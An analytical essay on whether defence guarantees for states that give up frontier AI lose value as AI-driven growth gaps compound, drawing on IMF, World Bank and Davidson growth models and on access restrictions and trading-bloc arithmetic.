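# AI growth gaps, future military power and the value of security guarantees

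## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building them. A government that wants fewer states to build such systems could promise to defend states that give up frontier AI. One economic objection to this exchange is that states that keep frontier AI may grow much faster than states that give it up, and wealth pays for armies. A promise of defence that looks generous when signed may then be worth less every year.

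### The bargain and its three parties

The forgoing state is the one that gives up building frontier AI, the protector is the state that promises to defend it, and the rival is the state it wants protection from. The objection matters most where the rival keeps frontier AI, because a rival without it would have no growth advantage to turn into weapons. The protector presumably keeps frontier AI too, since otherwise it would also fall behind.

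A state sacrifices less by not building frontier AI models than by not using them. If it can still rent them from the protector's companies, it may keep much of the economic benefit, so a lot depends on what the bargain allows. But rented access is easy to cut off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and governments and firms in allied countries lost access without warning.

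The bargain is only a proposal. No public record found up to November 2026 shows a state accepting one, though a private understanding between two governments might leave no public trace. The nearest signed document is the San Francisco Declaration of that month, between the United States and nine partners: the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy and networks that AI supply chains need. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The article mentions no promise to stop building AI and no new promise of defence.

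Nuclear policy has an older precedent. In *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) describes seven decades in which partners of the United States renounced nuclear weapons in return for its protection. The United States combined this protection with help for civil nuclear power to keep West Germany, Japan and Sweden from moving on to full weapons programmes.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a major flaw, because a country that gives up frontier AI may also be giving up economic growth. Giving up the bomb doesn't have to slow a country's economy, and West Germany and Japan both became rich under American protection. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) therefore treats AI as a mixture of earlier cases, with dangers like those of nuclear and biological weapons and economic costs like those of environmental rules.

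The most capable models currently come mostly from the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in a California law, which counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. On outside estimates up to July 2026, neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had reached it. Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 per cent, and Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. The two countries are still competing. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury Secretary, just back from the November 2026 summit, insists that American laboratories must keep their lead. *Domestic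 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives one reason to ask other states to abstain from frontier training, which is to keep it out of places where it is more likely to be unsafe or insecure. Every additional builder is also another competitor in a race and another target for thieves. Paying for abstention can also serve the payer's own geopolitical interests, which GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* counts among a state's motives for sharing AI's benefits.

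Most states that received such a request would therefore give up an option rather than a working programme. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A state that could never have paid that cost would face a wide growth gap with or without the bargain, so the sensible comparison is between having that gap with a security guarantee and having it without one.

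### The argument in five claims

Spelled out, the objection runs as follows:

1. States with frontier AI will grow much faster than states without it.
2. A state that gives it up will fall behind and stay behind.
3. The leaders' extra wealth will become military power.
4. A state should therefore care how it does compared with others, as well as how it does in itself.
5. So a guarantee given today will lose value.

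The argument begins with two economic claims, that AI speeds up growth and that a country that falls behind never recovers. The next claim is military, that greater wealth can be turned into weapons. The last two are about promises. Falling behind would be harmless if stronger states could reliably promise to leave weaker ones alone, so the argument has to claim that they can't. The conclusion concerns how long a promise of defence keeps its value.

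The argument needs all five claims. If AI raises growth only a little, there is little extra wealth to convert into military power. If the technology spreads quickly, the forgoing state is poorer for some years and then catches up. A rival that spends its new wealth on pensions rather than its military is no more dangerous than before. A state with good reason to trust its neighbour need not worry about the neighbour's growth. Even if the rival becomes both stronger and hostile, the guarantee may hold, because the protector also has frontier AI and may have grown just as fast. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But each claim can be true to a greater or lesser degree, so if one holds only weakly, the conclusion will more often be weaker than false.

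*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the closest published statement of the argument. Aarne and Petrie consider what a leading AI state could promise a lagging one. It could offer what they call a balance of power guarantee, holding back or sharing its technology so that no state gets too far ahead. Or it could keep advancing and promise not to threaten other states, which might mean not developing technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. They call this a sovereignty guarantee, and leading states would much prefer it.

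They worry that nobody can list in advance which technologies will matter. By the time an unforeseen one appears, the lagging state is at a massive technological and economic disadvantage and has little left to bargain with. They suggest that it may prefer to push for a balance of power guarantee early, while it still has leverage. They add that a lagging state with nuclear weapons could try later, but from a weaker position.

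This only partly applies to the protection bargain. The sovereignty guarantee is a promise not to threaten, made by the state that pulls ahead. The protection bargain also involves a third state, the protector, whose growth may offset the rival's.

How much of the chain people accept depends heavily on what they expect from AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose holders expect AI to take over AI research itself. They think even a small lead would then widen until nobody could close it, and the leader could easily neutralise every opponent's defences. Anyone who believes this will find the second and third claims nearly certain, and will see little use in a guarantee from a protector that has lost the race. Holders of the paper's "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of the work people do now,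 perhaps with far faster economic progress, but they don't expect weapons that let one state prevail over all others, so they can accept a large growth gap and still doubt that it decides wars.

The dominance camp has also proposed something close to the bargain. Amadori and colleagues quote the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly winning and then offer China and other adversaries noninterference and a share in the peaceful benefits in exchange for nonproliferation. Noninterference is a weaker commitment than a promise to defend them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would instead have every party give up superintelligence, so that no signatory pulls ahead of the others by building it.

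### Growth, and two ways of measuring a gain

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. The steel in a car is not counted separately, because the price of the car already includes it. GDP growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that includes earlier growth, so small differences in growth rates become large differences in GDP over time.

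Take two economies of 100 units each. The forgoing state grows at 2 per cent a year and the rival at 5 per cent. (These rates are for illustration and forecast nothing.) After ten years the forgoing state has 122 units and the rival 163. After twenty-five years they have 164 and 339. If the two start equal, the forgoing state's size as a fraction of the rival's after t years is

((1 + g_f) / (1 + g_r))^t

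where g_f and g_r are the growth rates of the forgoing state and the rival. With these rates the fraction falls to one half in about 24 years.

The forgoing state gains 64 per cent in absolute terms over the twenty-five years, and its people live a good deal better than before. But it loses heavily in relative terms, starting as its rival's equal and ending at less than half the rival's size. This relative loss is alarming for the state's defence, even though the absolute gain is good for its economy.

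Which minister has the better case depends on the effects of anarchy. In international relations, the term refers to the lack of any authority above states to enforce their promises, rather than to chaos. A court can make a company honour a contract, but nobody can make a great power keep its promises. Scholars have long disputed how much this should make states care about relative gains.

Finke argues that if the signatories to an AI agreement have no technical way to stop one another's AI development, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, though Finke considers it uncertain whether they will. An AI-rich economy that no longer needed its poorer partners would have one less reason to keep its word to them, whether it was their protector or their rival.

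### Promises of defence

A security guarantee is a promise to defend another state if it is attacked. Ideally the protector never has to act, because the rival expects it to and so does not attack. Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on another state by threatening to respond on its behalf, with nuclear weapons if necessary. A state will clearly fight for its own cities, but it may not be willing to risk them for someone else's. An opinion essay in American Affairs gives the usual shorthand for this problem, "Los Angeles for Tallinn", and concludes that the American guarantee is a signal and not a binding promise. Even if that is so, a fair chance that the protector would fight may be enough to deter a rival.

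The protector also has to maintain threats that it might otherwise drop. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that China, Russia and countries of the Global South criticize the guarantees for making an American pledge never to use nuclear weapons first unacceptable to America's allies.

Doubts about these promises have arisen for reasons unrelated to AI. Chevreuil interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities about "friendly proliferation", the idea that Washington might allow or help some allies to get nuclear weapons. Of these, 21 said the outlook on the idea in their circles was negative, and 19 said it was positive, mixed or improving. Chevreuil links the debates in allied countries to worsening threats from Russia and North Korea and to falling confidence in American protection.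 A guarantee could therefore lose value for purely political reasons even if the growth gap stayed at zero, and it would be a mistake to attribute that loss to AI.

### Three meanings of "worth less"

People who say that a guarantee will be worth less may mean that it will remove less danger, that the protected state will be less safe even with it, or that the protector will be able to ask for more in return. These three things can change in different directions, as an example with invented numbers shows.

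Suppose that the forgoing state faces a 10 per cent chance of attack over the next decade without a guarantee and a 2 per cent chance with one. The guarantee lowers the risk by 8 percentage points. Now suppose that the rival grows rich and arms, and the chances rise to 30 per cent without the guarantee and 6 per cent with it. The protected state is three times as likely to be attacked as before, but the guarantee now lowers the risk by 24 points, also three times as much as before, so giving it up would be a worse mistake. The guarantee would do less only if the promise itself weakened, for example because the protector fell behind the rival or lost interest. If that raised the chance of attack with the guarantee to 25 per cent, the guarantee would lower the risk by only 5 points.

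A protected state may have to concede more even if its protector keeps its promise. A state whose danger without protection has risen from 10 to 30 per cent will give up more to keep its protector, whether in military bases, trade terms or obedience in foreign policy, and the protector can work this out. Chevreuil cites William Foster, then head of the American arms control agency, who argued in 1965 that an ally with its own bomb escapes Washington's influence. A forgoing state that has fallen far behind is more open to its protector's influence, because it cannot credibly threaten to manage alone.

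## How large the growth gap could be

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from too small to notice to an economy that doubles every three years. A security guarantee has to last for decades, and over that time these different growth rates would compound into very large differences in economic size.

### Twenty years of compounding

Suppose two economies start equal and one grows each year by a factor of (1 + d) relative to the other. After t years the ratio between them is

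(1 + d)^t

The gap d is roughly the difference between the two growth rates. (In the earlier example of 5 per cent against 2, it is 1.05 / 1.02 − 1, or 2.9 per cent.)

| Yearly gap d | Ratio after 10 years | Ratio after 20 years | Years until the leader is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 70 |
| 3% | 1.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 23 |
| 10% | 2.6 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 7 |
| 26% | 10 to 1 | about 100 to 1 | 3 |

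The last row describes one economy growing at 30 per cent a year and another at 3, so the first gains about 26 per cent on the second each year. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the United States 25.1 per cent of world GDP and China 16.8 per cent, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If two economies started out equal, a gap of 1 per cent kept up for twenty years would leave them closer in size than the United States and China are now, and a gap of 3 per cent would leave them somewhat further apart. A gap of 26 per cent would leave them roughly as far apart as the United States and a country with a quarter of 1 per cent of world output.

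All of this assumes that the growth gap lasts, but many forecasts are of a one-off rise in the level of GDP. If AI makes a country 5 per cent richer over ten years and then adds no further growth, the ratio rises to 1.05 and stays there.

### What economists forecast

Daron Acemoglu of MIT published the best-known cautious estimate in 2024. Aghion and Bunel used the same framework that year and got a figure about ten times as high. As Cerutti and colleagues set it out, both estimates multiply a few shares together:

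productivity gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of total cost

- Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 per cent over ten years
- Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 6.8 per cent over ten years

The two published totals differ because Aghion and Bunel use higher values for three inputs. They expect AI to reach three times as much of the work, to be worth using on about twice as large a share of that work, and to save 50% more each time it is used. A labour share of 0.57 reproduces both totals.

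Both estimates are out of date, since they draw on studies of the AI tools of 2023 and 2024. Acemoglu's assumption that only 23 per cent of exposed work is worth automating is probably the most outdated input. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from April 2026, reports that prices for using AI fall by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the model. But if all the exposed work became worth automating and nothing else changed, Acemoglu's estimated gain would rise only to about 3 per cent over the decade.

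The IMF paper is the most useful of the conventional forecasts here because it compares countries. Cerutti and colleagues start from a productivity gain in a benchmark country b and scale it for every other country i:

gain_i = (preparedness_i × exposure_i) / (preparedness_b × exposure_b) × access_i × gain_b

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI can affect. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, on which the United States scores 0.77 and China 0.64. Access equals 1 if a country can get AI technology freely. The results go into a model of the world economy in which firms respond by investing and countries trade.

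In the high case, AI adds 5.4 per cent to American GDP after ten years and 4.4 per cent in the EU and Switzerland. It adds 4.7 per cent in a group of other advanced economies that includes Japan, South Korea and Australia, 3.5 per cent in China and 2.7 per cent in low-income countries. In the low case, every figure is about a third as large. Even in the high case, the United States pulls ahead of China by only 1.8 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.2 per cent a year, which is far below the first row of the compounding table.

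In the same model, AI raises productivity more in services that countries don't trade, such as health care and education, than in traded goods and services taken together, which makes the currencies of the advanced economies lose some value. The gap would therefore be slightly smaller at market exchange rates than in real output.

The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects estimates from a wider range of studies. The Great Divergence was the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the paper examines whether AI could cause another. None of these figures is a growth gap, so the table below converts some of them into gaps by making the harshest assumption, that the rival gets the whole gain and the forgoing state gets nothing.

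| Estimate | Extra GDP after 10 years | Yearly gap if the other state gains nothing | Ratio after 20 years if the pace continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (United States) | 0.9 to 1.6% | 0.1 to 0.2% | at most 1.03 to 1 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case (United States) | 5.4% | 0.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Goldman Sachs (world) | 7% | 0.7% | 1.1 to 1 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers, highest figure (world) | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3 to 1 |
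| Aldasoro and colleagues (United States) | 20 to 45% | 1.8 to 3.8% | 1.4 to 2.1 to 1 |

In the most optimistic of these, by Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, AI affects every sector of the economy at least somewhat. Combined with total exclusion, this would make the rival's economy about twice the size of the forgoing state's in twenty years. For comparison, the Council cites a study estimating that the whole information technology revolution raised American GDP by about 14 per cent.

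The Council's list includes two growth figures of 45 per cent. Aldasoro and colleagues' figure is a total gain over ten years, which makes the economy 1.45 times its old size. The other is an annual rate from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson on machines that can do every human task, and it makes the economy about 41 times its old size in a decade. The Council's analysis covers only AI that replaces part of human labour, so it leaves out Hanson's case. Almost every other official forecast leaves it out too, so a reader who thinks AI will soon do nearly all human work has little reason to trust these forecasts.

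Of the official sources, the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) considers the largest boost to growth. It reports estimates from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year and builds three scenarios for 2026 to 2039. The most ambitious assumes that the whole world repeats the fastest decade of productivity growth on record, about 2.7 per cent a year instead of the expected 0.8. The scenarios give every country the same boost, so they show no gap between countries, and the World Bank calls this assumption especially optimistic for developing countries. If one state got the extra 1.9 points a year and another got none, the first state's productivity would rise by about 30 per cent relative to the second's by the end of 2039.

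### The case for growth of 30 per cent a year

The much larger estimates assume that AI can replace workers. In 2021, Tom Davidson made the case for growth of 30 per cent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch reviewed the arguments in a later paper, which Discover Magazine describes. An economy can reinvest its income in more land, power stations and computers, but it can't buy more workers. Once AI can do their work, the economy can buy more labour too, and the supply of workers no longer limits growth.

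Suppose machines can do all the work, one unit of machinery makes one unit of output a year, and the economy reinvests 30 per cent of its output. Ignoring wear, the stock of machines and output would both grow by 30 per cent a year. If a fixed number of people still had to run the machines, each new machine would add less output than the one before and growth would fade. The reinvestment rate is realistic, since China already invests about 30 per cent of its GDP. The assumed productivity of the machines is more doubtful. In a modern economy, capital produces roughly a third of its own value each year, which would give growth nearer 10 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent would therefore require capital about three times as productive as today's.

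Erdil and Besiroglu dismiss physical limits as an obstacle to explosive growth for the foreseeable future, because sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much power as people use. (If energy use grew in step with output at 30 per cent a year, it would take 26 years to grow a thousandfold, not much longer than the twenty years the table covers.) They expect difficult tasks such as robotics to delay explosive growth rather than prevent it. They think the need for humans to supervise unreliable AI probably won't prevent it either, though they can't rule this out. They take regulation most seriously, giving it up to a one in three chance of preventing explosive growth. Overall they consider such growth about as likely as not by the end of the century, which is a long time for anyone negotiating a treaty now.

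The bottleneck objection seems to me stronger than this list makes it sound. *Reworded as arithmetic*, it goes like this.

If every product needs two kinds of work in fixed proportions, each taking half of all working hours, and AI makes one kind instant and free, everyone moves to the other kind and output doubles. It cannot rise further, however good the AI becomes. More generally, if AI takes over a share s of the work and the rest stays as slow as before, output can rise at most by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Reaching the compounding table's ratio of 6.7 to 1 this way would require AI to take over 85 per cent of all work within twenty years, and reaching 100 to 1 would require 99 per cent. According to the World Bank, studies of the United States estimate that AI will make between 5 and 15 per cent of tasks more productive. If AI took over 15 per cent of the work, output could rise by at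 most 18 per cent in total.

This is a simplification, because people can substitute cheap things for expensive ones, and AI might also speed up the remaining work by improving tools and science. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on an IMF workshop in December 2025 where participants reached a similar view, with energy supply, slow-moving organisations and jobs that require a human to be physically present as the likely bottlenecks. They thought that the share of tasks AI automates would probably matter more for growth than how well it does each one.

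If investors expected explosive growth soon, they would demand higher real interest rates now, and Barhoumi and colleagues see little sign of this in current rates. Investors have missed large changes before, so this is only weak evidence against explosive growth in the next few years, and it reveals little about growth in the 2040s.

### What the figures show by 2026

AI's effect is clear in investment figures but very hard to find in productivity figures. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in April 2026 that macroeconomic data did not yet reflect AI adoption, according to Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point in March, noting that American productivity growth had picked up four or five years earlier, before generative AI could have caused it. The IMF's *World Economic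 Outlook, April 2026* (2026) projects world growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2027, and lists a reassessment of hopes for AI productivity among the risks that could lower growth.

The larger forecasts could still be right. The Council of Economic Advisers points out that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. AI may take similarly long to raise productivity.

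High investment in AI does not by itself rule out the lowest forecasts, because building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. The Council calculates that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and it says this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts, but its footnote says that the figure comes before any productivity gains. Asoodani (2026), in *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*, reports a similar effect worldwide in July 2026, with spending on AI softening the damage from the conflict in the Middle East.

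American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. The Chinese figure understates the country's total spending because much of it comes from the state, which the White House estimates spent $56 billion in 2025. The White House also puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent in May 2025, based on a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of that capacity.

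Use of AI is far more spread out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3 per cent of people in the countries studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, and the United States came twenty-fourth. Business use is still limited. In a European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025, 27 per cent did not use AI and only 7 per cent used it significantly. The World Bank wrote in June 2026 that fewer than one in five American firms used it. Within Europe, Romanian firms adopt AI at an eighth of the Danish rate.

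These are measures of use, and nobody has yet turned them into a convincing measure of growth by country. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* is an early attempt.

A 2025 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements tests whether industries that rely on knowledge work grew faster in countries that were better prepared for AI, using data on 16 industries in 56 economies. It compares 2022 with 2023, the first year in which most people could use a chatbot, so anything else that favoured knowledge industries in rich countries that year would produce the same pattern.

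Ordinary differences in growth are still much larger than any attributable to AI. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that China needs almost 4.2 per cent growth a year from 2026 to 2035 to meet its goal for income per person. G7 growth has averaged 1.1 per cent a year since late 2022. If both rates held for twenty years, China's economy would be 1.8 times as large relative to the G7's as it was at the start. States have reason to worry about such a shift with or without a bargain over AI.

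### What a state gives up

A state that stops building frontier models might still buy full access to them. It might instead get access late or only to weaker versions, or do without advanced AI altogether.

The IMF formula has no term for whether a country builds AI. A country's gain depends on its workforce, its preparedness and its access to AI, which is why Japan and South Korea are in a group that gains 4.7 per cent when the United States gains 5.4 per cent. Cerutti and colleagues also test a case in which poorer countries other than China have only half as much access. Their productivity gains halve, and their GDP gains fall by about 1 percentage point, from around 3 per cent.

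The next table extends this to a forgoing state that is already rich. Its entries are ratios between the builder and the forgoing state after ten years, starting from parity. It assumes that full access brings 87 per cent of the builder's gain (4.7 divided by 5.4), restricted access brings half of the builder's gain, and no access brings none. In the last column, the builder grows at 30 per cent a year and normal growth is 3 per cent.

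| What the forgoing state may use | AI adds 5.4% over the decade | AI adds 45% over the decade | Builder grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.3 |
| Restricted access | 1.03 | 1.18 | 3.0 |
| No advanced AI | 1.05 | 1.45 | 10 |

The choice between the three options hardly matters for security under the IMF's assumptions, but under explosive growth it matters more than almost anything else in the bargain. In that case, a state that agrees not to use AI, as well as not to build it, takes an enormous risk.

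An ally's growth gap with its rival also matters, and the rival may gain less from AI than the United States does. In the IMF's high case, Japan or South Korea gains more than China, 4.7 per cent against 3.5, as long as it keeps full access. China gains less in the model because so many of its people work in manufacturing. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong if AI improves robots and factory machines as much as office work.

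Late access can also leave a state far behind, but unlike exclusion, it doesn't widen the relative gap every year. Suppose the forgoing state follows the same path as the builder, L years behind. If the builder grows at a constant rate g, its economy stays (1 + g)^L times as large as the forgoing state's unless the delay gets longer. At 5 per cent growth, a one-year delay leaves the builder 5 per cent larger. At 30 per cent growth, the same delay leaves it 30 per cent larger, and a three-year delay makes it 2.2 times as large.

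Current delays are short, at least for the models themselves. The White House quotes a Microsoft finding that seven countries have a model among the world's top 200, and that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trails the United States by 11 months. Many Chinese models are open, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, and no foreign supplier can switch off a copy that a country already holds. If the best open models come from China, the American lead of around seven months that Finke reports roughly indicates how far behind a state would be after losing access to American systems. That state would still need chips to run the models and, if China is the rival, would depend on China to keep publishing them.

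Some historical evidence suggests that a state can prosper by using technology invented elsewhere. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on how widely a country adopts a general-purpose technology across its economy than on whether it invented it. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar argument about AI, treating deployment as fairly independent of development. A country with good internet connections, reliable electricity, competitive firms and a willing government could adopt AI quickly without leading in research. Some countries also earn a lot from AI without building frontier models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan makes roughly 90 per cent of certain chemicals that chip factories need.

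### What stays with the builder

One weakness in the case for adoption is that most of the known innovation from AI so far, such as new methods of finding drugs, has come from countries with the leading models and scientists, according to the same Council on Foreign Relations article. If that continues, countries that only adopt AI will get the productivity gains of today's office software, while the new industries will go to the countries that build it.

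Profits are another concern. American models received 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025, and Barhoumi and colleagues warn that the advantages of scale in computing and data can lead to markets where the winner takes most of the income. The IMF model allows for little of this, because it assumes that sellers in AI-intensive industries charge 25 per cent above cost at home but only 5 per cent above cost on exports to most countries, and that no companies are foreign-owned. Cerutti and colleagues say that their results hold under other assumptions about these margins, but it isn't clear that they tested anything like a monopoly on machine labour.

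Still, fees alone produce a limited gap. If the forgoing state pays 2 per cent of its GDP to foreign AI companies every year, its income stays 2 per cent lower than it would otherwise be, but the gap does not widen. If the companies belong to the protector, the money enriches the protector rather than the rival. The fees would matter much for defence only if they took a large part of national income, which could happen only if AI were doing a large part of the nation's work.

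The builder's control over computing power is less secure than its share of data centres suggests. Taiwan's TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Even after TSMC committed up to $165 billion to factories in Arizona, the United States expects to make only about 28 per cent of leading chips by 2032. But a forgoing state outside this supply chain lacks Taiwan's leverage and may have to wait for chips that builders want for themselves.

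The best model may be the hardest thing to buy. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it limited the preview to selected organisations for fear that others would use it for cyberattacks. Two months later the American licensing order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's two most advanced models. A state with a contract for full access could therefore still find itself in the second or third row of the table, after reorganising its offices and factories around the missing systems. Some studies suggest it could even become poorer. Cerutti and colleagues cite work by Alonso and others in which robots that replace unskilled workers enrich advanced economies and may shrink the GDP of developing ones.

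England tried to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning their export and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. According to Discover Magazine, Erdil and Besiroglu consider these bans largely ineffective. An AI model that runs only in its owner's data centre is easier to guard than a spinning machine because customers never hold a copy. The owner can also use it to design the next model before anyone else has used the first. If that speeds up research enough, the owner's lead could grow instead of staying fixed. Davidson's 2025 essay and RAND's model of decisive economic advantage examine this possibility.

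## When an early lead becomes permanent

The first country to build very advanced AI will probably be richer than the others for some years. Its lead will last only if being ahead makes it grow faster still, and if other countries can't copy its technology quickly enough to make up the difference.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. The United States produces about eight times as much as Britain, and it would still do so in a century if both grew at 3 per cent a year, or if both grew at 30 per cent. The gaps in the previous section arose because one country grew faster than another. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes a case where both countries follow the same growth rule and the larger one still pulls away.

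Davidson expects growth to speed up as an economy gets bigger after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. Such an economy can use its output to buy more labour, but in the earlier example of an economy run by machines, that alone produced fast growth at a steady rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why growth might also accelerate. Twice as many factories make twice as many goods, and if the larger population of AI systems also finds better ways of working, output more than doubles.

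Davidson uses the same equation for every country:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the country's output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. Differentiating gives dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate is k times current output, and an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table shows two economies that start at 100 and 50 units, with k set at 0.0003 so that the larger one begins with ordinary growth of 3 per cent a year.

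| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% | 50 | 1.5% | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 143 | 4.3% | 59 | 1.8% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 250 | 7.5% | 71 | 2.1% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30% | 91 | 2.7% | 11 to 1 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 300% | 99 | 3.0% | 101 to 1 |

A few months after year 33, the formula divides by zero and the larger economy becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so the equation can only describe growth before energy, materials or ideas run short. It does show how late the warning might come. Over the first twenty years the ratio rises from 2 to 3.5, which a government could easily attribute to ordinary differences in policy, and most of the widening happens in the last three years.

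The smaller economy reaches 100 units about 33 years after the larger one did, so its delay stays the same. Under steady growth the ratio between them would also stay fixed, as with late access to AI, but when growth speeds up, the same delay produces a larger ratio every year. Davidson gives the example of a leader that is 50 per cent larger when both countries grow at 3 per cent, which puts it 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large.

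An early lead can keep widening even if output doesn't reach infinity in finite time. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the milder curve e^(t²), on which the growth rate rises steadily. If one country is one unit of time ahead of another on this curve, its economy is e^(2t+1) times as large. The ratio is about 2.7 at the start, 20 after one unit and 150 after two. The example doesn't indicate how long a unit is, so it could be a year or a generation.

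Davidson thinks one country could end up with nearly all of world output only if economies eventually doubled every couple of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a scenario that comes close, in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years. If three quarters of the factories are making new ones, the total grows by 75 per cent every two years and doubles about every two and a half. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the growth models and finds their results extremely sensitive to assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how quickly it spreads and how much it helps with new ideas.

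### Why a bloc needs more than half of world output

Davidson concludes that the biggest trading bloc would grow fastest, whichever country is biggest. If the United States and Britain trade freely, for example, each can use the other's machines and inventions, so it makes more sense to treat them as a single economy.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with everyone else and the others kept trading with one another, they would form a bloc three times its size. Under the equation they would also grow three times as fast, and the American share would shrink towards zero. A country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output to outgrow a united rest of the world. If the others didn't trade among themselves, the leader would only have to be larger than each of them. Davidson also doubts that the United States could get from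 a quarter to a half by negotiating trade deals with countries one at a time, because it has little to threaten them with and its own share would shrink without a deal.

He does think that AI could raise one country's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 72 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from such a small share that other countries still produced most of the world's output at the end of it.

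A bloc could pass the mark without any such rise. Davidson's figures for the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, a majority so thin that losing Japan's 4 per cent would end it. A member that forgoes building AI would have some leverage while the majority stayed thin. It would also share in the bloc's growth, so under this argument its choice of trading partners matters more to its future size than whether it builds AI itself.

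No country or bloc makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips involves many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover much of what ASML and others already know. Davidson supposes that a sudden break would cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and growth would be so fast that it might recover within weeks or months. It might also avoid the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, or by threatening a break to get better terms.

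This works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose a leader with 60 per cent of world output loses two thirds of its production, while the others lose half of theirs. Each side then produces 20 per cent of the original world output, and the leader's advantage is gone. Countries that control scarce parts of the supply chain could deliberately make the damage unequal.

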